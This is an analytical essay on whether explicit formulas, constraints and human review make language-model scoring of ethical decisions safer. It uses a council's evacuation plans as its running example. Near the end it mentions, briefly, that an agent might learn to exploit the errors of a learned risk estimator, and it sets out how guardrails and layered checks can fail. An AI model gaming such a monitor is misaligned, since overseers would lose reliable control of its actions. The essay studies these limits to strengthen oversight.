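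Moral constraints have the same weakness. Suppose a contractor submits ten versions of a plan, each with a true rights score of 0.66. The threshold stops any one version 79 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one version passes 91 per cent of the time (1 - 0.79¹⁰).

### Risk matrices

Asking for categories instead of precise numbers can also produce wrong rankings. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood category and severity category. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10 per cent. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

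Suppose a procedure scores likelihood as 1 below 30 per cent, 2 from 30 to 70 and 3 above that, scores severity out of 100 using the same cutoffs, and multiplies the two scores. A harm with a 29 per cent chance and a severity of 100 scores 1 × 3 = 3. A harm with a 31 per cent chance and a severity of 31 scores 2 × 2 = 4, although its expected loss is only 9.6, compared with 29 for the first harm.

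Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likely harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes this combination as quite common. Suppose the probability and severity of each harm, both on a scale from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75. A two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5 and rates a harm Medium if one score is above 0.5 and Low if neither is. A harm with a probability of 0.60 and a severity of 0.15 is Medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. One with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, with an expected loss of 0.14. In this set, every Medium harm has a smaller expected loss than every Low one.

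Drawing the categories better helps only partly. Harms with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells of a grid have straight edges, so some cells will always mix larger and smaller risks. Cox showed that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix satisfies some basic consistency requirements. That scheme gives every harm in the lowest likelihood band the lowest priority, however severe, so a catastrophe with a 5 per cent chance would get the same priority as a nuisance.

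Sorting scores into categories also leaves the original errors in place. Wall (2011) points out in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that an expert first makes an unreliable estimate, then has to interpret a vague label, and the matrix combines the results. If the boundary between Low and Medium is 0.30, a language model whose estimate varies between 0.28 and 0.32 will switch between the two labels, and the label hides how close the estimate was to the boundary. Coarse labels are easier for people to check, but a designer can get that benefit by showing the label beside the number.

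### Averaging and panels of models

If each of k scores has an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 - r) / k)

Averaging more scores shrinks only the second term. With s = 5 and independent errors, averaging ten scores cuts the standard deviation to 1.6 points. With r = 0.5, it falls only to 3.7 and stays above 3.5 however many scores are averaged. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that all the scores share. A second scorer adds less when its errors correlate with the first scorer's, even though correlation between the errors for two options helps in comparing them, as noted above.

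By the same formula, a panel of k scorers is equivalent to k / (1 + (k - 1) × r) independent scorers, which never exceeds 1/r. Most measurements of r come from tasks outside ethics, and they usually use answers marked right or wrong instead of graded scores.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured forecasts made by copies of a single model, using models from families such as Llama, Mistral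 and GLM-4.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models, answers from a safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

If the first figure applied to the council's totals, averaging the three frontier models would cut the error from 5 points to 4.2 and the chance of choosing the wrong plan from 34 to 31 per cent.

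The small open models' errors are more independent, but also more frequent. When Hossain and colleagues added five of these models to six frontier models, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On general answers, its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, below the 93.3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety dataset, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent.

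Errors in graded ratings may be at least as correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and subtracted a person's rating from each model's. The differences had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make a panel of any size worth at most about 1.5 models with independent errors. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because any quirk in the person's rating appears as an error in every model's rating.

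*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. The same problem affects this figure, since two forecasters who always answer 50 per cent have perfectly correlated errors because both miss by the same amount every time. The models' shared bias is harder to explain away. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average was still about 11 points too high. Adding 0.11 to both plans' injury probabilities would cut plan A's lead from 3 points to 0.8, and the models' agreement would not reveal the error.

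*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their average accuracy predicts, even if neither influences the other. But difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the agreement here. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators to adjust for difficulty, and on the main dataset it explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlations between frontier models on general answers also barely changed.

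The evidence shows that models' moral judgements differ from people's in shared ways, which may or may not be errors. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people who rated whistleblowers on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, the models rated altruistic motives 1.13 points higher than people did and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The models agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts, and the human annotators on 88 per cent. On everyday cases, the moral principles the models cited overlapped by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 between the annotators and 0.35 between annotators and models.

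A second model therefore tends to judge a case the same way as the first. If the shared departures from addition that Zhang and colleagues found are errors, their ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

### Weighting by consensus, and discussion

A plain average counts unreliable models as much as reliable ones, so a designer might give the more reliable models more weight. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, do this without knowing the right answers. Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku scored 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1 for acceptability under each of five moral theories. The method assumes that each case is either acceptable or not. It uses the scores to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable, then estimates how each model scores acceptable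 and unacceptable cases, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A model that separates the two kinds of case clearly and consistently gets more influence.

To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. In a plain average, the fake model was closer to the collective verdict than any real model, presumably because its extreme scores outweighed the moderate scores of the others. It had little effect on the result of their method, which therefore gives useful protection against a broken scorer.

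The method offers no protection against shared bias, because it measures reliability against the panel's own consensus. If three models overlook residents who can't use stairs and the fourth doesn't, the method rates the fourth as unreliable. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence, not correctness. They also retrained part of Llama 2 13B, the model furthest from the consensus, raising its agreement on deontology from 38 to 59 out of 100. A designer who did this to every dissenter would raise r and lose much of the benefit of having a panel.

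In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they estimated the weights from the right answers. On two of the three datasets, the best single model beat the whole panel.

Discussion between models can shift their average rating. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes and compared their ratings with those of a model working alone. The six models tested included GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three. Overall, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by a factor of about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect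 harm, such as flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and their answers may be better or worse than the individuals'. This is a problem for a council because the format causes the shift. If the council set a rights threshold using separate scores, and discussing a case first raised the models' rights scores in the same way, the threshold would become more lenient. The order of speaking also matters. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, in more than 30,000 debates on everyday dilemmas, GPT-4.1 was the least likely of three models to change its verdict when all answered at once and the most likely to conform when they answered in turn. A designer who wants discussion to produce new arguments should record each model's score beforehand.

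### Sensitivity analysis

Because averaging leaves so much error, the procedure should also report how easily a change in the scores would change its choice. The simplest way to measure this is to change one score at a time until a different plan ranks first. The last column of this table shows the size of the change needed, divided by the errors assumed earlier.

| Plan A's score | Value | Plan A loses at | Distance in standard deviations |
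|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare gain | 70 | Below 67 | 0.75 |
| Probability of injury | 0.10 | Above 0.1375 | 1.1 |
| Severity | 80 | Above 110, which is off the scale | 3 |
| Rights | 0.74 | Below 0.70 | 0.8 |

The council learns that the severity score can't change the result by itself, but that ordinary errors in any of the other three scores could. The council can run the same calculation on its own choices, such as the threshold and the exchange rate between injury and welfare.

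The analysis needs no model calls beyond those used to estimate the errors. Its main weakness is that it misses combinations of errors. If the welfare gain falls by 1.5 and the probability rises by 0.02, each change is only about half the distance in the table, but plan A's total drops to 58.9 and it loses. Repeating the calculation thousands of times with random errors in all the scores would catch this, if the designer also knows how the errors are correlated. Neither version detects a bias common to all the runs or shows the council what to do with a fragile result.

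### Intervals and worst cases

Some rules account for the uncertainty by replacing each score with a range. If every score can vary by one standard deviation in either direction, plan A's total runs from 53.9 (66 - 0.135 × 90) to 69.5, and plan B's from 52.1 to 65.3.

Interval dominance rejects a plan only if its highest possible total is below another plan's lowest. The ranges here overlap, so neither plan is rejected. With ranges this wide, plan A would need a lead of more than 14 points to win outright. The rule prevents unsupported choices, but it often leaves the decision unmade. It can also be too cautious, because it ignores errors that the plans share. If plan A leads by 1 to 5 points in every run that scores both plans together, it is consistently ahead, but the rule still keeps both plans because their ranges overlap.

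A worst-case rule always selects a plan. Here it compares the lowest totals and selects plan A, by 53.9 to 52.1. But if the council also applies the rule to the rights score, it must use plan A's lowest score, 0.69, and the constraint excludes the plan. The outcome then depends on how wide a range is, which gives plan B's supporters a reason to argue that plan A's effects are hard to predict. The rule also disadvantages any new kind of plan, even one that is probably better.

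Ben-Haim suggests a compromise. The council sets the lowest total it would accept and chooses the plan that could absorb the largest error before falling below it:

robustness = (estimated total - lowest acceptable total) / error

Suppose plan A's error is 5 points and plan B's is 3. If the council needs a score of at least 50, plan A's robustness is 12 / 5 = 2.4 and plan B's is 9 / 3 = 3, so plan B ranks higher. If it needs at least 57, plan A's robustness is 1.0 and plan B's is 0.67, so plan A ranks higher. The ranking changes when the required minimum is 54.5. This rule makes the council's caution explicit, but it requires one more number that no evidence can supply.

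### Referring close calls to people

The procedure can also end without a choice when the lead is small. The table assumes that plan A is truly better by 3 points and that the totals have independent errors of 5 points.

| Refer if the measured lead is below | Chooses A | Chooses B | Refers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never refer) | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 5 points | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| 9 points | 20% | 4% | 76% |

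A 9-point margin nearly eliminates wrong choices by the rule in cases like this one, but sends three quarters of these cases to people. People would review a smaller share if most decisions had a clear winner. The council can also put a margin around the threshold. If it refers plans with rights scores between 0.65 and 0.75, the chance of wrongly excluding plan A falls from 21 to 4 per cent, and the chance of a referral is 54 per cent.

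Referral takes time, which matters when a building may collapse. It helps only if the people who take over make better decisions in close cases than the rule produces. They should see the facts before the scores, or the scores may anchor them.

Some designers would refer a case to people when several models disagree, but this misses errors that all the models share. In Kohli's main test, unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. A rule based on disagreement would have referred none of the wrong unanimous answers, which were about one in eleven. The council would also have to send people a random sample of clear cases, and pay for reviews that mostly confirm the result.

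## Whether the explicit procedure adds safety

Averaging leaves many errors in the scores, and referring close calls to staff is expensive, so the council may wonder what it gains from having a formula at all. The case for a wrapper rests on four premises:

- Judging the parts of a decision separately is more accurate than judging the whole.
- A fixed formula applies the same values every time.
- Visible numbers let people catch errors.
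- Hard constraints hold whatever the scoring model outputs.

These are largely separate reasons, so a wrapper could be worth having even if only one of them held.

### Simple formulas against human judges

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared judging the parts with judging the whole. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies in which people and weighted-sum formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

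| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The weights were random except that each had the right sign, yet on average they beat the judges in all four cases. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the doctors' codings did.

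Dawes also describes a public decision with the same division of labour as the council's. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers had the policymakers name the qualities that mattered (stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury, not endangering bystanders) and had ballistics experts score each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it.

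All the studies in the table had an outcome to check the predictions against, which a rights score lacks. Dawes recommends formulas even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment, but he infers this from cases where the outcome could be measured.

His reassurance about weights also transfers poorly. He points out that moderately different weights usually produce similar rankings: if X and Y are unrelated qualities on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the general formula is

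correlation of the two sums = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This falls to 0.5 when r is -0.5 and to zero when r is -0.8. Once the council has discarded every plan that is worse than another on both welfare and rights, any remaining plan that does better on one does worse on the other. That makes r negative, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

### The same comparison with language models

Dawes's explanation is about people, and a language model may have different strengths. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) reports that scoring criteria separately works better than a single overall judgement in tasks that depend on logic. But *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found the opposite on one of its datasets. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, judged how well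 reference material supported an answer. Judging the whole answer against a detailed rubric was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than splitting it into parts and judging each one, mostly because the models misjudged partly supported answers when they split them. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate.

A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), explains that splitting a judgement into parts can make omissions harder to detect. SafetyAnalyst had this problem when it left out the babies who might eat honey. Overall, it did no better than asking GPT-4 directly.

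The best-known result in favour of splitting is DeLLMa, which Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built for decisions under uncertainty. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, with a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and code converts these words into probabilities.
3. Code draws possible futures from those probabilities. The model ranks combinations of a future and an action, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the rankings into utilities.
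4. Code averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

In one test, models had to choose which of several fruits would earn a Californian farmer the most the following year. DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.3 per cent of problems, compared with 33.3 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, when asked directly. In a similar test with shares, the figures were 64.2 and 35.0 per cent.

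These gaps are less decisive than they look, because the 120 fruit problems are all the possible sets of two or more from the same seven fruits in one year's harvest. Knowing only which fruit came first would settle 63 of them, and guessing at random would get about 30 per cent right. A method could therefore do very well or badly on this test by luck.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's probabilities with equal ones for every value. In this smaller version of the test, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, although Claude 3's fell from 40.8 to 32.5. With GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare specific futures, with little from its forecasts. *PlanU* (2025) later retested DeLLMa on block-stacking plans, using the much weaker Mistral 7B. DeLLMa beat step-by-step prompting on short plans but did much worse as the number of steps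 grew.

UtilityMax provides newer evidence, though it puts the formula inside the prompt. Marom asked three models to recommend ten films to each of 20 users. A recommendation counted as a success if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it at least 4 out of 5. The formula multiplied the predicted rating by the probabilities of the two genres.

| Successful recommendations | Ordinary prompt | Formula in the prompt |
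|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 49.6% |

In the ordinary prompt, the user was in the mood for comedy and romance films, which could mean films of either genre. The formula required both. Marom did not test a plain sentence with the same content, so the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than the mathematics.

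### What a formula can repair in a reasoning model

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making a bad decision. A model can misjudge the probabilities, or it can judge them well and then choose an action that doesn't follow from them. An external formula can correct only the second mistake.

Suppose the council must decide whether to empty the building tonight. A needless evacuation counts as a loss of 3 points, and leaving people in a building that collapses counts as a loss of 7. Evacuating has the lower expected loss if the probability of collapse is above 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30. The evidence supports a probability of 0.40, but the model outputs 0.20.

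| Action | Expected cost at the true probability |
|---|---|
| Stay, as the formula recommends given 0.20 | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 |
| Evacuate | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |

The formula does not correct the wrong probability, so the council loses 1 point. If the model had chosen the action itself, it might have chosen to evacuate despite reporting 0.20, and the formula would have replaced a good decision with a bad one. This can happen in practice. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3 8B chose better actions on average than its stated probabilities implied.

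In the main test, each model received a table of past cases and estimated the probability of an outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, it made a decision under nine different pairs of costs. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes that led to losses on the simplest tables. On more complex tables, their losses came mainly from wrong probabilities. When the researchers supplied the probabilities, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning reliably chose the right action. Without reasoning, it did so only 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

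*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 12 billion parameters often acted against probabilities they had just stated. A council that must run a small model on its own computers, perhaps for privacy, could avoid those mistakes by using code to choose the action from the model's stated probabilities. This would probably add almost no accuracy for a frontier model that reasons before answering.

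These tests supply the costs and have a correct answer. They don't show whether a model weighs welfare against rights better with a formula or without one, because nobody has a correct answer to compare its results with.

### Fixed weights and shifting scores

A formula applies the same weights to every contractor and every building, but a model that weighs the considerations itself may not. The amount of money it treats as equal in value to a life can change with the kind of text it is writing, and Yamin and colleagues found that models often misapplied the losses a user had told them to use.

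But values also enter through the scores. Suppose the scoring model gives a broken hip a severity of 60 for a young resident and 40 for an old one. The code contains no weight for age, yet the council is treating the young resident's injury as one and a half times as bad. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the young resident having longer to live with the injury. Either way, the council never voted on this weighting, and an auditor who reads only the code will not find it.

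The stakes can also affect the probabilities a model gives. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues wrote up 200 cases from public datasets, such as a student who might drop out of university. They asked models for the probability of the event from the evidence alone, then asked again with the cost of each mistake added. The small models changed their probabilities, although the costs are not evidence of whether a student will drop out. A designer can reduce this effect by leaving the weights out of the prompt that asks for probabilities, but the council's file will still describe who could be hurt.

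Replacing the scoring model can change the policy without any change to the code. If a new version gives severity scores half as high, the effect is the same as halving the weight on injuries.

Writing down fixed weights is still useful because it makes problems easier to trace. If the council's decisions start to favour the young and the weights haven't changed, the cause must lie in the scores or the cases. But fixing the weights doesn't make them good. SafetyAnalyst's formula nearly ignores unlikely catastrophes, and it will do so in every case.

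### Whether people catch the errors

Liu and colleagues say that people can use DeLLMa's intermediate steps to audit its decisions, but they did not test whether people could find mistakes in those steps. Most experiments on this question concern explanations of factual answers, and none of the experiments described below used ethical scores.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The share of wrong answers that each group accepted can be calculated from its published accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted.

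| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Only the arguments on both sides clearly raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so Palod and colleagues overstate the case when they call it, like the one-sided explanations, persuasive but not informative. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, people who saw a one-sided argument accepted more than half of the wrong answers,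 and a table of scores that ends by naming a winner resembles a one-sided argument.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

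People seem to do better when they see evidence before a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Gemini models for factual errors. An AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority view of human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3 per cent.

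Showing the model's labels, confidence and explanations led people to rely on it too much. The benefit of the evidence also faded as the raters gained practice, so a council can't test its display once and assume it will keep working.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same asymmetry on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers helped them when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 questions where it was wrong.

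People sometimes trust AI advice too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Such teams know a lot about the questions, but a councillor who has never run an evacuation is less able to reject a p of 0.10.

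People may also trust a system less without changing how they use it. The 26 participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) reported less trust in a research assistant when it showed the evidence for each claim, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

### False precision

Totals such as "62 against 59" can make estimates look more precise than they are. If each total has an independent standard error of 5 points, plan A would need a true lead of about 12 points to reduce the chance of the totals ranking the plans in the wrong order to 5 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a true lead of about 5 points would be enough.

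Repeating the calculation can increase misplaced trust in the result. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), a small interview study, one participant who saw ten matching answers took the match as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. A scoring model that repeats a mistaken score ten times would give the same impression.

Words are not an adequate substitute for numbers, because "a low risk of injury" is harder to check than "a 10 per cent risk". If the contractor's records show three serious injuries in ten evacuations, a reader can see that they conflict with a p of 0.10. A rights score of 0.74 can't be checked this way because the reader has nothing to compare it with.

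The council could therefore show each probability beside the records that support it, and replace the rights score with the facts behind it, such as how many residents have refused to move. Instead of two totals, it could show that plan A leads by 3 points and that errors of the usual size reverse a lead that small about one time in three. Nobody seems to have tested whether councillors would make better decisions with this display, but it would at least stop them from treating a 3-point lead as decisive.

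### What a hard constraint can guarantee

A programmer can prove that the council's code never selects a plan with a rights score below 0.70. The proof covers every possible input, so even a persuasive report cannot make the code break this rule. But the proof covers only the step from the score to the action. If the model gives a score of 0.70 or higher to a plan that deserves 0.66, the plan can still pass without contradicting the proof.

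Some constraints don't depend on the model's scores. The council could forbid any move unless a medical crew has checked in at the building, or forbid removing any resident listed in a register of refusals. A plan that broke either rule would be rejected even if the model gave it a perfect rights score. These constraints offer the strongest protection in the design because they still work when the scoring model fails completely.

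The constraints depend on whoever records the facts. If the contractor keeps the register, the contractor can leave names out. If a language model fills it in from residents' letters, as a GRACE-style system might, the constraint again depends on a model. The constraints also cover only the harms that somebody foresaw. A rights score can respond to an unforeseen problem, such as a resident whose carer lives in the flat next door, and removing the score altogether would lose that ability.

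Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks in sequence. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three residents. The first layer checks that the plan follows the instructions and ethical rules. The second checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movements for collisions and excessive force.

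If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ - 2

If three layers each work with probability 0.95, all three work with probability at least 0.85, even if their failures aren't independent. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly for language-model agents, partly because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. The estimates would also stop being valid whenever somebody updated the model.

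Their bound applies when each layer guards against a different danger and every layer must hold. If the council instead wants a second check to catch what the first misses, shared errors matter much more. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad plans, the share that gets past both is 1 per cent when their errors are independent, 5.5 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10 per cent when the checks always fail together.

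### Bounds on the probability of harm

A more ambitious guarantee would cover the risk estimate itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that uses the evidence to assign probabilities to several theories of how the world works. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The invented example below applies this guardrail to the council, which will accept at most a 0.10 risk of serious injury.

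| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Risk of injury if true |
|---|---|---|
| The stairs are sound | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| The stairs are weak | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| The stairs are about to fail | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average risk is 0.054, so an ordinary expected-value rule allows the move. The cautious guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. When α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and uses a risk of 0.30, which blocks the move. When α is 0.01, it keeps all three and uses a risk of 0.60.

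Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the theories the guardrail keeps. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ multiplied by the true theory's prior probability. If that prior was 0.01 and the council wants 95 per cent assurance, α must be below 0.0005. With α that low, the guardrail has to keep very improbable theories, and it may block almost everything.

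They demonstrated this trade-off with a simulated gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every action, which left little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The limit on each action's risk should also account for the number of actions, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 risk of an explosion, will cause one 93 per cent of the time.

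The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those considered, someone has specified what counts as harm, and a computer can calculate the probabilities. A scoring model that outputs a p of 0.10 meets none of these conditions. Running it ten times does not produce ten theories, because every run may leave out the same risk, such as the stairs.

Bengio and colleagues list the errors of a learned risk estimator as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them. They also note that, while the records are accurate, data cannot distinguish "no harm occurred" from "nobody recorded any harm". If contractors report their own injuries, the council would face the same difficulty as soon as one stopped reporting.

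### Human experts and models without a formula

A wrapper has to be better than what the council would otherwise use, and human experts are noisy too. In a study Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 per cent of the time on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80 per cent of the time.

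Dawes also reports that a formula fitted to a judge's own past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the judge does. For the grades in Illinois, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's policy and removes the variation from case to case, although random weights did just as well in that study. A designer could try fitting a formula to a language model's past decisions in the same way.

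Several people judging together are more accurate than one, but they make some of the same mistakes, as models do. Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote, with between five and six ratings per sentence. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent by majority vote. On questions of preference, Liu and colleagues agreed with one another on 77.5 per cent of the comparisons they made to check DeLLMa, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 70.4 per cent.

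Experts can visit the building, question the residents and be held accountable for their advice. A scoring model costs much less, and the council can rerun it on an altered file to see which changes affect a score. This test hardly works with an expert who remembers the first version. The Denver case suggests using experts for the few scores that decide the result and leaving the weights to elected officials.

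The council could also let a strong reasoning model choose the plan directly. That would avoid the distortions of forcing judgements onto a scale, and the model could consider factors that no score covers. But the council would lose its fixed weights and its clearest way to trace a mistake. It could still keep the constraints on observable facts, because those work equally well with a model that uses no formula.

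Running both the formal procedure and a model's direct choice, then examining the cases where they disagree, would use the strengths of each. Agreement between them would be weak evidence if the same model produced the scores and the direct choice.

### Tests of a wrapper

The most informative test compares the same scoring model with and without the formula on past decisions with known results, then shuffles the scores between plans and runs the formula again. If the decisions are about as good with shuffled scores, the numbers contribute little, however reasonable they look. Few published systems have passed both parts of this test.

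To find out whether values leak into the probabilities, the council can keep the evidence fixed, change only the stakes, and see how far p moves. Some movement is random. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculate how much to expect when they compare one new answer with the average of five earlier ones:

expected difference = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

Here σ₁ is the spread of answers when the prompt mentions the stakes, and σ₂ is the spread when it doesn't. If both are 0.05, the average difference will be about 0.044 even if the stakes have no effect, but an average difference of 0.10 would show that the stakes do have an effect.

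Reviewers need their own test, which the council could run by preparing 40 files and planting an error in half of them, such as a p of 0.03 beside records of three injuries in ten evacuations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* stresses measuring both whether reviewers catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose reviewers who see the scores catch 14 of the 20 errors but also reject 8 sound files, while reviewers who see only the evidence catch 12 and reject 3. The first group judges 26 files correctly and the second 29, so showing the scores made the review worse.

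An easy way to test a constraint is to give the code a plan that the council would never allow and assign that plan perfect scores for welfare, risk and rights. If the code selects the plan, the constraint relied entirely on the scoring model.

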